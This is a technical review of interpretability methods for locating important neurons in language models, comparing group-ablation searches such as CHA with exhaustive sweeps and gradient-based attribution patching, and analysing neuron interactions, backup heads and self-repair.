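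Restoring a group's normal values in a run where the behaviour is absent can reveal redundant neurons that removal misses, as in Heimersheim and Nanda's either-or circuit. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing one of GPT-2 small's main name-copying heads lowered the logit difference by only 0.29, while restoring it to a disrupted run raised the difference by 2.58. The gap measures the interaction between that head and the rest of the model.

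But restoration misses components that depend on others. Nine heads in the same circuit help detect the repeated name and pass on its position. All nine ranked among the top 26 heads by removal, but only one did by restoration, because the heads that use their output were still disrupted. Running both searches covers more cases but takes about twice the compute, and each search needs its own version of the safety condition. Restoration is also awkward to use when searching for single neurons. Arora and colleagues needed about 200 hidden units to preserve a simple grammatical preference, so restoring one neuron may rarely produce a correct answer.

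Gong and colleagues look for backups by first removing the components known to matter, then testing whether each remaining component has a larger effect than before. When they removed the three main name-copying heads, the method ranked a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single-head ablation. The method depends on removing the right components first. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, no better than chance.

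Vaidyanathan and colleagues disagree that some of these heads are backups. They found that three of the four heads that most resemble the main name-copying heads had nearly the same effect whether or not the main heads were present. Gong and colleagues set removed heads to zero, whereas Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced them with values from other prompts, which may explain part of the disagreement.

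A group search could use the same idea by keeping the neurons from a first search ablated while it searches the rest. In CHA's arithmetic experiments, ablating all the listed neurons would probably leave few correct answers to test, because between them they could flip every sum the model originally got right. The second search would have to ablate only a few of them at a time, or measure changes in the margin instead of flips. If two neurons back each other up equally well, the first search finds neither, so the second can't start with either one ablated.

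## How strongly do neurons interact in real language models?

The effects of neurons in some groups are almost perfectly additive, while other groups have joint effects opposite in sign to the sum of their members' individual effects. Much of the difference probably comes from which neurons the researchers chose and how they scored the output, though in one case the measurements may be wrong.

### All the subsets of twelve units

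Yavuz ran the most complete measurements, prompted by a demonstration from the interpretability company Goodfire. Goodfire had changed Qwen3-32B's answer to the *Lion King* question from "Scar" to "Simba" by removing 18 neurons. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers didn't change the answer. To find out how the neurons in such a group combine, Yavuz used groups of twelve hidden MLP units, small enough to test all 4,096 subsets.

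The first study used ten two-option questions about capital cities and the small model Qwen3-0.6B. Yavuz zeroed each unit in two layers, one at a time, and kept the six with the largest effects. Six more came from a gradient-based ranking, so that units with weak individual effects could also be included. The effect of a subset was almost exactly the sum of its members' effects. A straight line fitted to the data had a slope of 1.00 and an R² of 0.99, meaning that the sums accounted for 99% of the variation. None of the 660 pairs interacted noticeably, and ten new questions gave the same result.

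One likely reason is that the intervention was mild, since zeroing all twelve units removed only 27% of the model's margin. The same units had almost no effect when Yavuz replaced their values with those from other capital questions. The units in a group can therefore have additive effects without carrying any information about the question.

The second study used two-step questions like the one about *The Lion King*. For each question that a model answered correctly, Yavuz selected twelve units and set them to the values they take when the model is asked only the first step. This typically lowered the right answer's logit by 3.7 and raised the first-step answer's by 4.1. Doing the same to twelve random units from the same layers never flipped an answer.

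| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Questions flipped by all twelve units | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Questions flipped by a single unit | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Questions with two separate subsets that each flip the answer | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| R² of the additive prediction | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with a noticeable interaction | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |

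The slopes mean that a subset's effect is typically about 80% of the sum of its members' separate effects. This is compatible with so few interacting pairs because Yavuz counted a pair only if its interaction exceeded 5% of the full group's effect, or three times the rounding error if that was larger. Twelve units form 66 pairs, so an interaction of about 0.4% of the group's effect in each pair, far too small to count, is enough to bring the group's effect down to 78% of the sum.

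Such small interactions matter more in larger groups, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size. Suppose all units have equal effects and each pair's interaction reduces the joint effect by 4% of one unit's effect. The joint effect of 12 units is then 78% of the sum of their individual effects, but for 26 units it is only 50%. At 51 units it would be zero, so in practice interactions among three or more units would probably slow the decline. Near-additivity among twelve units is therefore weak evidence about a layer of 1,536 coordinates.

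It is more important for the search whether units in a group can cancel each other's effects, because a group test could then miss a subset that works. In the four questions where the full group failed to flip the answer, none of its subsets flipped it either, so testing all twelve units together would never have led the search to discard a working subset. This is encouraging, but Yavuz selected these units because they push the answer in the same direction, which makes cancellation unlikely.

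The full group of twelve neurons flipped the answer to 28 questions, but a single neuron could do so for only 8 of them. For the other 20, a search that scored groups only by whether they flipped that question's answer would have kept the full group, split it and eventually returned nothing.

Separate subsets that each flip the answer aren't necessarily backups for one another. Suppose each of the twelve units lowers the margin by 1, and the margin is 3.5. Any four units would flip the answer, so there are three separate sets of four even though the effects are additive. The data fit this explanation. Separate subsets existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose the cutoff of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact contrast is less reliable than the general pattern.

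The units were also specific to their questions. On its own question, a group typically lowered the margin by 152% to 189% of its original size, depending on the model, but on other two-step questions it lowered the margin by only 9% to 18%. A search that averaged over a mixture of such questions could easily miss these units.

### Do neurons cancel each other out?

Himanshu Mishra got a much less encouraging result in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*. Mishra studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 250,880 hidden MLP units and writes out its reasoning before it answers. Mishra ablated groups of units and measured the change in the model's average loss on its reasoning about school maths problems. The loss is minus the log probability, so a positive effect means the ablation made the reasoning less likely.

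To see whether the effects were reproducible, Mishra split the problems into two halves, ranked the groups by their effect on each half, and compared the rankings.

| Units in each group | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 3 | −0.37 |
| 30 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.78 |

The typical effect of a single unit was smaller than the rounding error, so the ranking of single units was, unsurprisingly, mostly noise. A few units could still have strong effects, because a rank correlation mainly reflects the many weak units. If the same ten units out of 1,000 were the top ten in both halves, and the rest were in random order, the correlation would be only about 0.03.

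Mishra then took 50 groups of 100 units and compared each group's joint effect with the sum of its units' separate effects. All 50 sums were negative, but 45 of the joint effects were positive. The joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out.

The joint effect and the sum of the individual effects can differ in sign only if the interactions are larger than the sum or the measurements contain errors. Cancellation between units that raise the loss and units that lower it can't explain this result, because the sum already includes that cancellation, and without interactions the joint effect would equal the sum.

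Errors are plausible because the single effects are so small. Suppose Mishra compared every ablation with the same unaltered run, and rounding made the loss in that run 0.00002 too high. Every effect would be 0.00002 too low. That is a fifth of the smallest change Mishra could distinguish from rounding error, so it would hardly affect the measurement of a group. But the sum of 100 single effects would include the error 100 times and be 0.002 too low, which could make it negative for every group. Independent random errors would instead make about half the sums negative.

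The number format makes such errors more likely. Mishra used bfloat16, which stores only two or three significant digits. Yavuz used the same format for the two-step questions and found that repeating an intervention with a different batch size and no cached results could change the margin by up to 0.5 logits. To limit the problem, Yavuz included an unaltered run in every batch. Yavuz also reran the study of capital cities in a more precise format because bfloat16 was not precise enough for single units.

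Another possible source of error is the way Mishra estimated the single effects. According to the limitations section, Mishra used attribution patching for neurons, so the single effects would be gradient estimates rather than ablation results. These estimates had a rank correlation of only 0.65 with true ablations and failed a validation check that Mishra had set.

Gradient estimates could also all be wrong in the same direction. A gradient estimate follows a straight line, but the loss curves upwards as the logits change. If the logits respond roughly linearly to a unit, the estimate will be too low whether ablating the unit raises or lowers the loss. Adding up 100 estimates would also add up these shortfalls.

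One could separate these explanations by dividing each group of 100 into ten groups of ten, measuring the effect of each, and adding up the results. If a constant error in each measurement causes the gap between the sum and the joint effect, the gap should shrink to about 9% of its original size, because the sum now contains ten errors instead of 100. If the gap comes from interactions spread evenly over all pairs, about 91% of it should remain, because only 450 of the 4,950 pairs are in the same group of ten.

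For now, the experiment is good evidence that typical hidden units are too weak to measure one at a time with this score, but poor evidence that their effects cancel each other out.

*How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) provides better evidence of cancellation. The researchers divided the hidden units in the last MLP layer of a Qwen model and a Llama model into a selected eighth and the rest. In both models, the two parts pushed the output in opposite directions, which measuring the layer as a whole did not reveal. The cancellation was larger than for random groups of the same strength. Because these measurements use slopes, which add up exactly, the result can't be due to interactions. It suggests that testing a whole layer can understate what part of it does.

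### Dominance and overlap

Sovrano and colleagues give several hand-picked examples from their search of Qwen2-7B that show how unequal the members of a group can be. The clearest case of dominance is in layer 4, where they ablated MLP-output coordinates while the model did sums it normally gets right.

| Coordinates ablated | Flips where the rule holds | Flips where it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 475 | 99% | 100% |
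| First half (237) | 16% | 19% |
| Second half (238) | 100% | 99% |
| One coordinate from the second half | 97% | 100% |

A single coordinate accounts for almost all of the effect of the group of 475. The 237 coordinates in the other half together flip less than a fifth of the prompts, so large groups don't always have large effects. Because the single coordinate dominates, the result for all 475 doesn't show whether those 237 have any effect.

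The search kept two coordinates from the first half, which individually flip about 15% and 11% of the prompts where the rule doesn't hold. If they affected different prompts, together they would flip about 26%, but the whole half flips only 19%. Either the two flip some of the same prompts, or other coordinates in that half offset part of their effect.

How much two coordinates overlap can depend on the prompts. The two coordinates in layer 26 that flip many of the same prompts in one slice seem to overlap little in the other. Individually, they flip about 10% and 74% of the prompts in that second slice, and the group of 860 coordinates that contains them both flips about 85%, which is almost exactly the sum. This could be a coincidence, because the other 858 coordinates may also contribute.

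Small groups of hidden units also differ in how much they depend on a single member. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a group of six units associated with "an" before a vowel. The researchers ablated almost all the other hidden units in the same layers, then removed the six one at a time. The KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions move from the original ones, stayed between 0.06 and 0.07 whichever unit they removed, even the one with the strongest effect in isolation. In another group, associated with copying text from the prompt, removing one unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

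### Self-repair

Self-repair is the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate for an ablation. Kevin Wang and colleagues observed it in 2022 when they discovered GPT-2 small's backup heads, which help copy "Mary" to the output when the main heads are ablated. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between whole layers of a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model and named it the Hydra effect.

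Gong and colleagues measured how much the backups in GPT-2 small contribute by setting groups of heads to zero and recording how much the margin between the two names fell from its original 2.57.

| Heads removed | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 main copying heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Effects are close to additive within the main heads and within the backup heads, and they were also roughly additive in random sets of the same size. But removing both the main heads and the backups does about 0.72 more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each set alone. A search with a threshold of 0.5 would keep all eleven heads as a group, then discard them all if the first split separated the main heads from the backups.

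The backups also provide only about half of the compensation, and the rest is spread across heads that nobody had labelled as backups. When Gong and colleagues removed the three main heads, which directly contribute 2.52 to the margin, the direct contribution of the eight backups rose by 1.11 and that of the remaining 133 heads rose by 1.17.

When Gong and colleagues reduced the main heads' output to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of normal, the size of the backup heads' output rose by 3.8%, 7.7%, 11.4% and 15.0%. These nearly equal steps suggest that the backup heads respond in proportion to the reduction.

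Ahmad and colleagues tested this kind of proportional response directly in their study of true-or-false judgements. They varied the signal from the main neurons and measured how much a later component contributed to the right verdict. Within the normal range, the contribution was close to a straight line:

contribution = b + γλ

Here b is a constant and λ is the strength of the original signal. At λ = 1 the main neuron has its normal value, and at λ = −1 it has the value it takes on the matching statement with the opposite truth value. A negative γ means the component opposes the signal, so its contribution rises when the signal weakens.

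They fitted the line to three signal strengths and used it to predict the component's response at two others, with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of those opposed it. They had selected components associated with words such as "true" and "false", so the proportions may differ elsewhere in the models.

Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and probably has no single mechanism. Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of the apparent noise comes from the replacement values used in ablation. Replacing with zeros or averages corresponds to a different λ for each prompt, so the same kind of ablation can weaken the signal on one prompt and reverse it on another.

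The responses weren't perfectly additive, though. In models with two main neurons, slightly weakening both produced a larger response from later components than the sum of the responses to weakening each one alone.

Layers can also oppose each other without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous one had added. The average cosine similarity was about −0.2, where −1 means opposite directions and 0 means unrelated ones. The reversal grew roughly in proportion to the previous layer's contribution.

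Patrawala and colleagues found this in Qwen2, the family that Sovrano and colleagues searched, but not in GPT-2, so it is probably a different mechanism from GPT-2's backup heads.

Proportional compensation is relatively harmless for a search within a single layer. It can push a neuron below the threshold, but an exhaustive sweep would miss that neuron too. GPT-2's backup heads cause more trouble because the redundant components are themselves candidates.

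### Why the measurements differ

The table compares joint effects with the sums of separate effects.

| Components replaced | Output measure | Joint effect divided by the sum |
|---|---|---|
| 12 selected hidden units, capital questions | Logit margin | 1.00 |
| 12 selected hidden units, two-step questions | Logit margin | About 0.8 |
| 3 main copying heads | Logit margin | 0.9 |
| The same 3 heads and 8 backups | Logit margin | 1.9 |
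| 100 hidden units, maths reasoning | Average loss | About −0.1 |

How the neurons were chosen probably explains much of the difference. Yavuz chose units with large effects in the same direction, whereas the units in Mishra's groups had effects too small to measure reliably. Selection also made a large difference in Mishra's model, where ablating the highest-scoring 1% of hidden units (about 2,500) raised the average loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by 0.007 to 0.085.

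The output measure also matters. A logit margin measures the effect on one answer, whereas an average loss over a long piece of reasoning dilutes any effect confined to a few tokens. If ablating a neuron lowers the log probability of one token in 500 by 0.02, the average loss rises by only 0.00004, which is below Mishra's rounding error. The neuron might still be important for that token.

Replacement values closer to the originals tend to produce smaller interactions. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads in GPT-2 small by the effect of removing them and by the effect of restoring them. Without interactions, the two rankings would be identical. The correlation between them was 0.996 when the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, and 0.92 when they differed only in which names appeared where. It fell to 0.51 when the second prompt used three different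 names, and to 0.15 for the same comparison in GPT-2 medium.

Components that pass information to each other interact more. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested 36 pairs of heads in which one head helps supply the information that the other uses. In every pair, each head had a smaller effect once the other had been replaced. Yavuz found few interacting pairs among the hidden units, but used a much stricter cutoff and could not detect weak interactions.

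No study has changed only one of these factors while keeping the model and the neurons the same, so each factor's contribution is unknown.

Searching by splitting works best when a few neurons have much larger effects than the rest and push the output in the same direction. Searching one layer at a time avoids interactions between early neurons and the later neurons that compensate for them. The prompts' margins also need to be small enough for a single neuron to flip the answer, but not so small that almost any group can.

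Repeated splitting works worst for behaviours that depend on many weak neurons, such as long reasoning scored by average loss. In Mishra's model, stopping at groups of about 100 neurons would make more sense than reporting single neurons that nobody can rank reliably.

Before running a full search, a researcher can check the conditions by testing a few dozen groups and both halves of each. If a half flips many more prompts than the whole group, discarding groups with small effects is unsafe. If whole groups often flip prompts that neither half flips, the search is likely to need many tests and find few strong neurons. The check should include groups with small effects, because the search would discard these without testing their halves.

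## How many of the important neurons does the search find?

Contrastive hierarchical ablation (CHA) found 791 (66%) of the 1,198 strong neurons that exhaustive sweeps identified, using 2.14% as many tests. It found 79% of those whose ablation turns successes into failures, but only 11% of those whose ablation turns failures into successes.

### The comparison with full sweeps

Sovrano and colleagues ran both methods on arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2-7B and GPT-J-6B, and on the jailbreak benchmark in the two Qwen2 models. Each of these five combinations has two directions, giving ten comparisons. In the sweep, they counted an MLP-output coordinate as strong if it flipped at least 20% of the prompts on either slice. CHA searched the same candidates with the same prompt split.

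| Flip rate of the neuron alone | Found, successes into failures | Found, failures into successes | Found, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 30% | 436 of 632 (69%) | 11 of 159 (7%) | 447 of 791 (57%) |
| 30% to 50% | 209 of 219 (95%) | 6 of 55 (11%) | 215 of 274 (78%) |
| 50% or more | 121 of 121 (100%) | 8 of 12 (67%) | 129 of 133 (97%) |
| All strong neurons | 766 of 972 (79%) | 25 of 226 (11%) | 791 of 1,198 (66%) |

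(It is a coincidence that 791 is both the number of neurons found and the number in the weakest band.)

In the paper's published abstract, Sovrano and colleagues report a recall of 97% for the "highest-effect" neurons. These are the neurons with flip rates of at least 50%, and they make up only 133 of the 1,198 strong neurons. CHA missed four of them, all in the reverse direction.

The results for arithmetic also differ between models:

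| Model | Sums it gets right | Found, successes into failures | Found, failures into successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 72% | 120 of 160 (75%) | 11 of 168 (7%) |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 55% | 38 of 38 (100%) | 3 of 23 (13%) |
| GPT-J | 2% | 298 of 398 (75%) | 10 of 16 (63%) |

On the jailbreak benchmark, CHA found 310 of 376 strong neurons in the first direction and 1 of 19 in the reverse. Recall was lower in the reverse direction for all five combinations of task and model. But 168 of the 226 strong neurons in that direction come from the search on Qwen2-7B's arithmetic errors, so the overall recall of 11% mostly reflects that one search.

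### Why recall rises with strength

With 64 prompts per slice, CHA keeps a group if it flips at least seven prompts on either slice. A neuron with a flip rate of 50% flips at least 32 prompts on its own, so the search loses it only if some group containing it flips six or fewer, which is less than a fifth as many. A neuron with a flip rate just above 20% flips 13, so the search loses it if a group containing it flips less than half as many. Recall would therefore be higher for stronger neurons even if interactions weakened every neuron's effect by the same proportion.

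The misses are therefore also evidence of strong interactions. If the search and the sweep used the same 64 prompts per slice, each of the 206 neurons that CHA missed in the first direction belonged to a group that flipped less than half as many prompts as the neuron did alone. This could not happen under the union-of-flips model. There may have been far fewer than 206 such groups, though, since one discarded group can contain dozens of strong neurons.

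Some neurons in the weakest band may not really be strong. By the binomial formula, a neuron with a true flip rate of 15% on both slices has about a 29% chance of flipping 13 or more of the 64 prompts on at least one slice, which would make it count as strong in the sweep. Missing a neuron like that matters less than missing one with a flip rate of 40%.

In the first direction, CHA found 330 (97%) of the 340 neurons with flip rates of at least 30%. A researcher looking for such neurons should therefore search with a threshold of 20% and drop those below 30% afterwards.

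### What the search cost

The 2.14% figure seems to be CHA's total number of tests divided by the total for the sweeps. The plain average of the ten percentages is 2.42%. Neither figure includes the work of finding rules and calculating gradient scores, which both methods rely on.

The average differs greatly by direction. Searches for neurons that turn successes into failures used 4.35% of a sweep's tests on average, while searches in the reverse direction used only 0.49%. The reverse searches used fewer tests partly because they discarded large groups that contained strong neurons. On the jailbreak benchmark in Qwen2-7B, the reverse search used 0.04% of a sweep's tests, or about 40, and found none of the eight strong neurons. The model has 28 layers, so the search must have discarded most of them after a single test.

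The search for neurons that turn successes into failures on the jailbreak benchmark in Qwen2-1.5B used the largest share of a sweep's tests, at 10.27%. This model has fewer candidates, and 236 of them were strong. The formula for the ideal case gives an upper limit of about 4,000 tests to find 236 neurons among 43,008, and CHA ran about 4,400.

For arithmetic in Qwen2-7B, CHA searched about 100,000 candidates, of which 160 were strong in the first direction. The number of tests it ran was 1.96% of the number of candidates, which is below the formula's maximum.

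| Method | Tests | Strong neurons found |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | 100,000 | 160 |
| Recursive splitting, ideal case | up to about 3,290 | 160 |
| CHA, as measured | about 1,960 | 120 |
| Hwang's algorithm, ideal case | up to about 1,870 | 160 |

The figure for Hwang's algorithm comes from the bound that Baldassini and colleagues quote. That bound assumes error-free group tests, so the figure is not a prediction of what the algorithm would achieve on a real model.

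There are probably two reasons CHA used fewer tests than the formula for recursive splitting gives. First, it missed 40 neurons, so it didn't run the tests needed to isolate them. But even a search for 120 neurons could need about 2,570 tests if they were as far apart as possible. Second, the strong neurons were close together. Of the 50 strongest that CHA found, 42 were in two layers. If all 120 were distributed across layers in the same proportions as those 50, the ideal search would need at most about 1,800 tests.

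### The weak reverse direction

Strong neurons tend to have smaller effects in the reverse direction, but this explains almost none of the difference in recall. If CHA had found the same share of neurons in each strength band as it did in the first direction, it would have found 77% of the strong neurons in the reverse direction instead of 11%.

Sovrano and colleagues attribute the missed neurons to a failure of overtopping, in which large groups have weak effects and the search misses neurons near the threshold. They expect this failure when the model performs a task poorly or when the ablation has to produce the behaviour rather than suppress it.

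The data support the explanation about direction better than the one about poor performance. GPT-J gets only 2% of the sums right, yet CHA's recall for it in the first direction was the same as for Qwen2-7B, and its recall in the reverse direction was the highest of all. CHA also missed neurons well above the threshold. Of the neurons that could correct Qwen2-7B's arithmetic errors, it missed 44 of the 48 with flip rates between 30% and 50%, and two of the three with rates above 50%.

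The likely cause is that the damage from ablating a large group hides the corrections. One could test this by ablating progressively larger groups containing each neuron that CHA missed, from a pair up to the whole layer. The corrections should disappear gradually if many small effects add up, but abruptly if a few essential coordinates are responsible and one of them joins the group. The arithmetic search in Qwen2-7B missed 157 neurons, each contained in about 12 such groups, so this would take at most about 1,900 tests.

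A second experiment would leave the 160 coordinates already known to break correct sums out of the reverse search and test them individually. If they were masking the corrections, recall should rise sharply.

Starting with smaller groups might also help. Dividing 100,000 candidates into groups of 16 would require 6,250 initial tests, about 6% as many as a full sweep. If recall remained low, individual neurons' effects must be masked even in small groups, and a full sweep would be safer.

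### Raising the threshold

Sovrano and colleagues also varied the threshold for arithmetic in Qwen2-1.5B. They averaged these results over several searches and counted rule-bearing neurons rather than all strong ones.

| | Threshold 20% | Threshold 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Group tests | 824 | 225 |
| Reported cost compared with a sweep | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Rule-bearing neurons | 37 | 15 |
| Well predicted on all eligible prompts | 10 | 10 |

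(With 43,008 candidates, 824 tests would be 1.9% of one sweep. The reported percentages fit if they compare the tests with sweeps in both directions.)

The number of well-predicted neurons stayed at ten under the higher threshold, so a researcher who only wants neurons with reliable rules may lose little by raising the threshold. However, this result comes from one task in one small model, and none of the ten had a rule with an MCC of 0.85 or more.

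Lowering the threshold can make the search use almost as much compute as a sweep. In another version of the paper, the researchers advise against a 10% threshold for this reason, and because it produced many neurons close to the threshold. With 64 prompts per slice and a 10% threshold, two flips on either slice are enough to keep a group.

The 97% recall for the strongest neurons comes from searches with a 20% threshold, so it doesn't apply to a search at 50%. At 20%, a neuron that flips 32 prompts survives as long as the groups containing it flip at least seven. At 50%, those groups must flip at least 24, so a much smaller loss of effect would make the search miss the neuron. Recall for neurons just above 50% could therefore be considerably lower.

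### What the comparison leaves out

The sweeps cover only the candidates that CHA searched, so the recall figures don't account for attention heads, hidden MLP units or, in the larger models, the coordinates that the shortlist excluded.

The comparison also provides little evidence of how much recall varies between tasks and prompts. It includes only one division of the prompts for each setting, and the neurons within a search aren't independent, because a single wrong decision can discard many of them. Results on HANS, the sentence-comparison task, suggest that recall can be much lower on some tasks. In the other version of the paper, a sweep of Qwen2-1.5B found 157 rule-bearing neurons on HANS, while CHA found 26. Even if all 26 were among the 157, CHA would have found only 17% of the neurons found by the sweep.

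None of the models has more than about 7 billion parameters. Larger models usually have wider layers, so a search that starts with whole layers would start with larger groups, in which more neurons could interact. The existing results show no clear trend with size. CHA's recall in the first direction was higher in Qwen2-1.5B than in Qwen2-7B for arithmetic, but slightly lower for jailbreaks.

Even a search with perfect recall would leave out neurons that matter only together. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes an extreme case in two small Llama models. The researchers identified four critical neurons in each model and masked every subset of them. Masking any one, two or three caused mild damage, but masking all four increased perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) by up to five or six orders of magnitude.

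CHA might not even test such neurons together, because it searches each layer separately. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* describes groups of neurons that span many layers. The nine neurons in one group, associated with choosing between "there is" and "there are", are each in a different layer, from the first to the thirtieth. A search would have to form groups across layers to measure their joint effect.

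## What other methods find important neurons, and when do they do better?

Searching through groups is one of several ways to avoid testing every neuron. The fastest alternative estimates every neuron's effect at once from gradients. It beat every group method in a 2024 comparison, but it needs an output measure that changes smoothly, and it can miss neurons that exact ablation shows to be essential.

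### Attribution patching

Attribution patching is the simple gradient method that EAP-IG refines. It multiplies the change in a neuron's value by the slope of the output measure, and needs only two forward passes and one backward pass to score every neuron. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda gives the example of GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 attention heads. Patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, so it is roughly 30,000 times faster.

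The estimate treats the model as linear near the original run, so it works best for small changes. Nanda found it decent for the outputs of single heads and bad for the whole residual stream. Within a layer, a group's estimated effect is always the sum of its members' estimates, so a researcher can score groups without running the model again, but the scores contain no information about overlap or redundancy.

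Kramár and colleagues identified two ways the estimate can miss an important component. One is saturation, which is especially common in attention. When a head already gives one of two tokens 99.97% of its attention, as in the earlier softmax example, the slope is nearly zero. If patching makes the two tokens' scores equal, the estimated drop in the favoured token's attention is about 0.3 percentage points, but the real drop is 50.

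Their correction applies to queries and keys, the vectors from which a head calculates its attention scores. It recalculates the softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. Correcting all the queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. The correction doesn't help with a hidden MLP unit that acts through a saturated head in a later layer, because the estimate for that unit still uses the flat slope of the head's softmax.

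The other failure occurs when a neuron's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value.

To catch such neurons, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. Suppose the model has 13 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, and blocking each of 11 others gives 0.01. Blocking the neuron's own layer always gives 0, so they divide the sum, 1.11, by 12 rather than 13. The average is about 0.09, large enough for the neuron to get a proper test.

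This correction, called GradDrop, greatly improved the ranking of three badly underestimated hidden units in Pythia-12B. For two of them, the direct effect was 5 and 12 times the total effect, as expected if cancellation caused the underestimates. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

### The 2024 comparison

Kramár and colleagues compared attribution patching with Blocks, Hierarchical, random groups and one-by-one testing on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one prompt pair, the model had to name the country of a city, which was Barcelona in one prompt and Beijing in the other. Another pair came from random text, and two larger sets contained 100 and 120 pairs.

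They counted the forward passes each method needs to find the K neurons with the largest true effects. Each method first ranks all the neurons, and the experimenter then patches them one at a time in that order until all of the top K have been reached. The count includes both stages. If a ranking takes three passes to calculate and puts four of the top five neurons first but the fifth in 400th place, finding all five takes about 403 passes. With a perfect ranking, the patching stage would take five passes instead of 400.

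Attribution patching clearly beat the other methods, and the corrected version found some neurons that the plain version had ranked far too low. Blocks, Hierarchical and random groups all beat testing neurons one by one. The result doesn't seem to depend on carefully matched prompts, since attribution patching did only somewhat worse on the random text. The corrected version still missed a small minority of neurons, so finding 90% of the top neurons would take much less compute than finding them all.

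If anything, the comparison favours the group methods. Kramár and colleagues tried several block sizes, numbers of levels and inclusion probabilities for these methods, and kept the settings that used the least compute in the comparison itself. Attribution patching had no settings to tune. For Hierarchical, they split each block into three, because finding one important neuron among N takes about B log_B N tests when each block is split into B sub-blocks. Three is the whole number that minimises this, though it saves only about 5% compared with halving.

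But the experiment also suited gradients, because the output measure was the log probability of one token, and both the estimate and the exact test used the same replacement values. When the researchers instead restored components in a disrupted run, the corrected method did notably worse on the task of completing a sentence with the right name, and they had no satisfactory explanation for this.

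They recommend attribution patching for small components such as hidden units. For whole layers, where the linear estimate is less reliable, they suggest ordinary patching. If there are too many combinations of layer and position for that, they suggest a group method, preferring Blocks for one prompt pair and random groups for many.

### Newer ways to use gradients

More recent work has mostly compared gradient methods with each other. Arora and colleagues tested RelP, which computes gradients through a simplified copy of the model. The copy fixes the attention weights and the scale of each normalisation at their values on the current prompt, and treats the activation function as a fixed multiplier. RelP also halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two signals.

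Because of the halving, RelP's scores divide the output among the neurons, so they can differ from the effect of removing a single neuron even when the calculation is exact. In the earlier example of a gated unit that multiplies 3 by 3, an ordinary gradient gives each of the two neurons a score of 9, which correctly predicts the effect of removing it alone. RelP gives each neuron 4.5, so the scores add up to 9, the effect of removing both.

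On subject-verb agreement, RelP produced better sets of hidden units than integrated gradients, which averages the slope over several points. RelP also needed only one backward pass instead of ten. On a benchmark that uses whole attention heads and MLP layers, its advantage mostly disappeared. The score is the average gap between a circuit's behaviour and the full model's, so lower is better. RelP and the simple linear estimate both scored 0.08, two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.10 and 0.16, and random selection scored 0.74.

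Contextual decomposition, which uses no gradients, divides each activation into a part that comes from the component of interest and a remainder, then carries both parts through the network. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used it to look for the attention heads in three circuits that researchers had already worked out by hand. On average, it ranked a random head from the circuit above a random head outside it 97% of the time. It took seconds, whereas an earlier method based on patching often took hours.

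None of these scores measures what fraction of the individually strong neurons a method finds. A set of neurons can reproduce a behaviour even if it omits one of two redundant neurons, or if it contains only neurons too weak to change an answer on their own.

### Averaging over random groups

The random-group method is the subsampling described earlier. It compares the average effect of groups that contain a neuron with the average effect of groups that don't, so every test gives some information about every neuron.

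To see where its bias comes from, suppose that only pairs interact. Write p for the probability of including each neuron in a group, and σ(n, m) for the interaction between neurons n and m. The average effect of the groups that contain n is

I({n}) + p Σ I({m}) + p Σ σ(n, m) + p² Σ σ(m, m′)

Here m and m′ are neurons other than n. Each of them is in the group with probability p, and each pair of them with probability p². For groups without n, the average is

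p Σ I({m}) + p² Σ σ(m, m′)

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves I({n}) + p Σ σ(n, m), the biased result given earlier. Kramár and colleagues tried p = 1% and p = 3%, after finding early on that larger values consistently did worse.

Even with a small p, the estimate can miss a neuron that matters. If the neuron's own effect is 0.5 and its interactions sum to −50, the expected estimate is zero at p = 1% and −1 at p = 3%. A change like this is a sign of bias. If neurons interact only in pairs, a researcher can remove the bias by tripling the first estimate, subtracting the second and halving the result, which gives 0.5 here. The corrected estimate is noisier, so it needs more groups.

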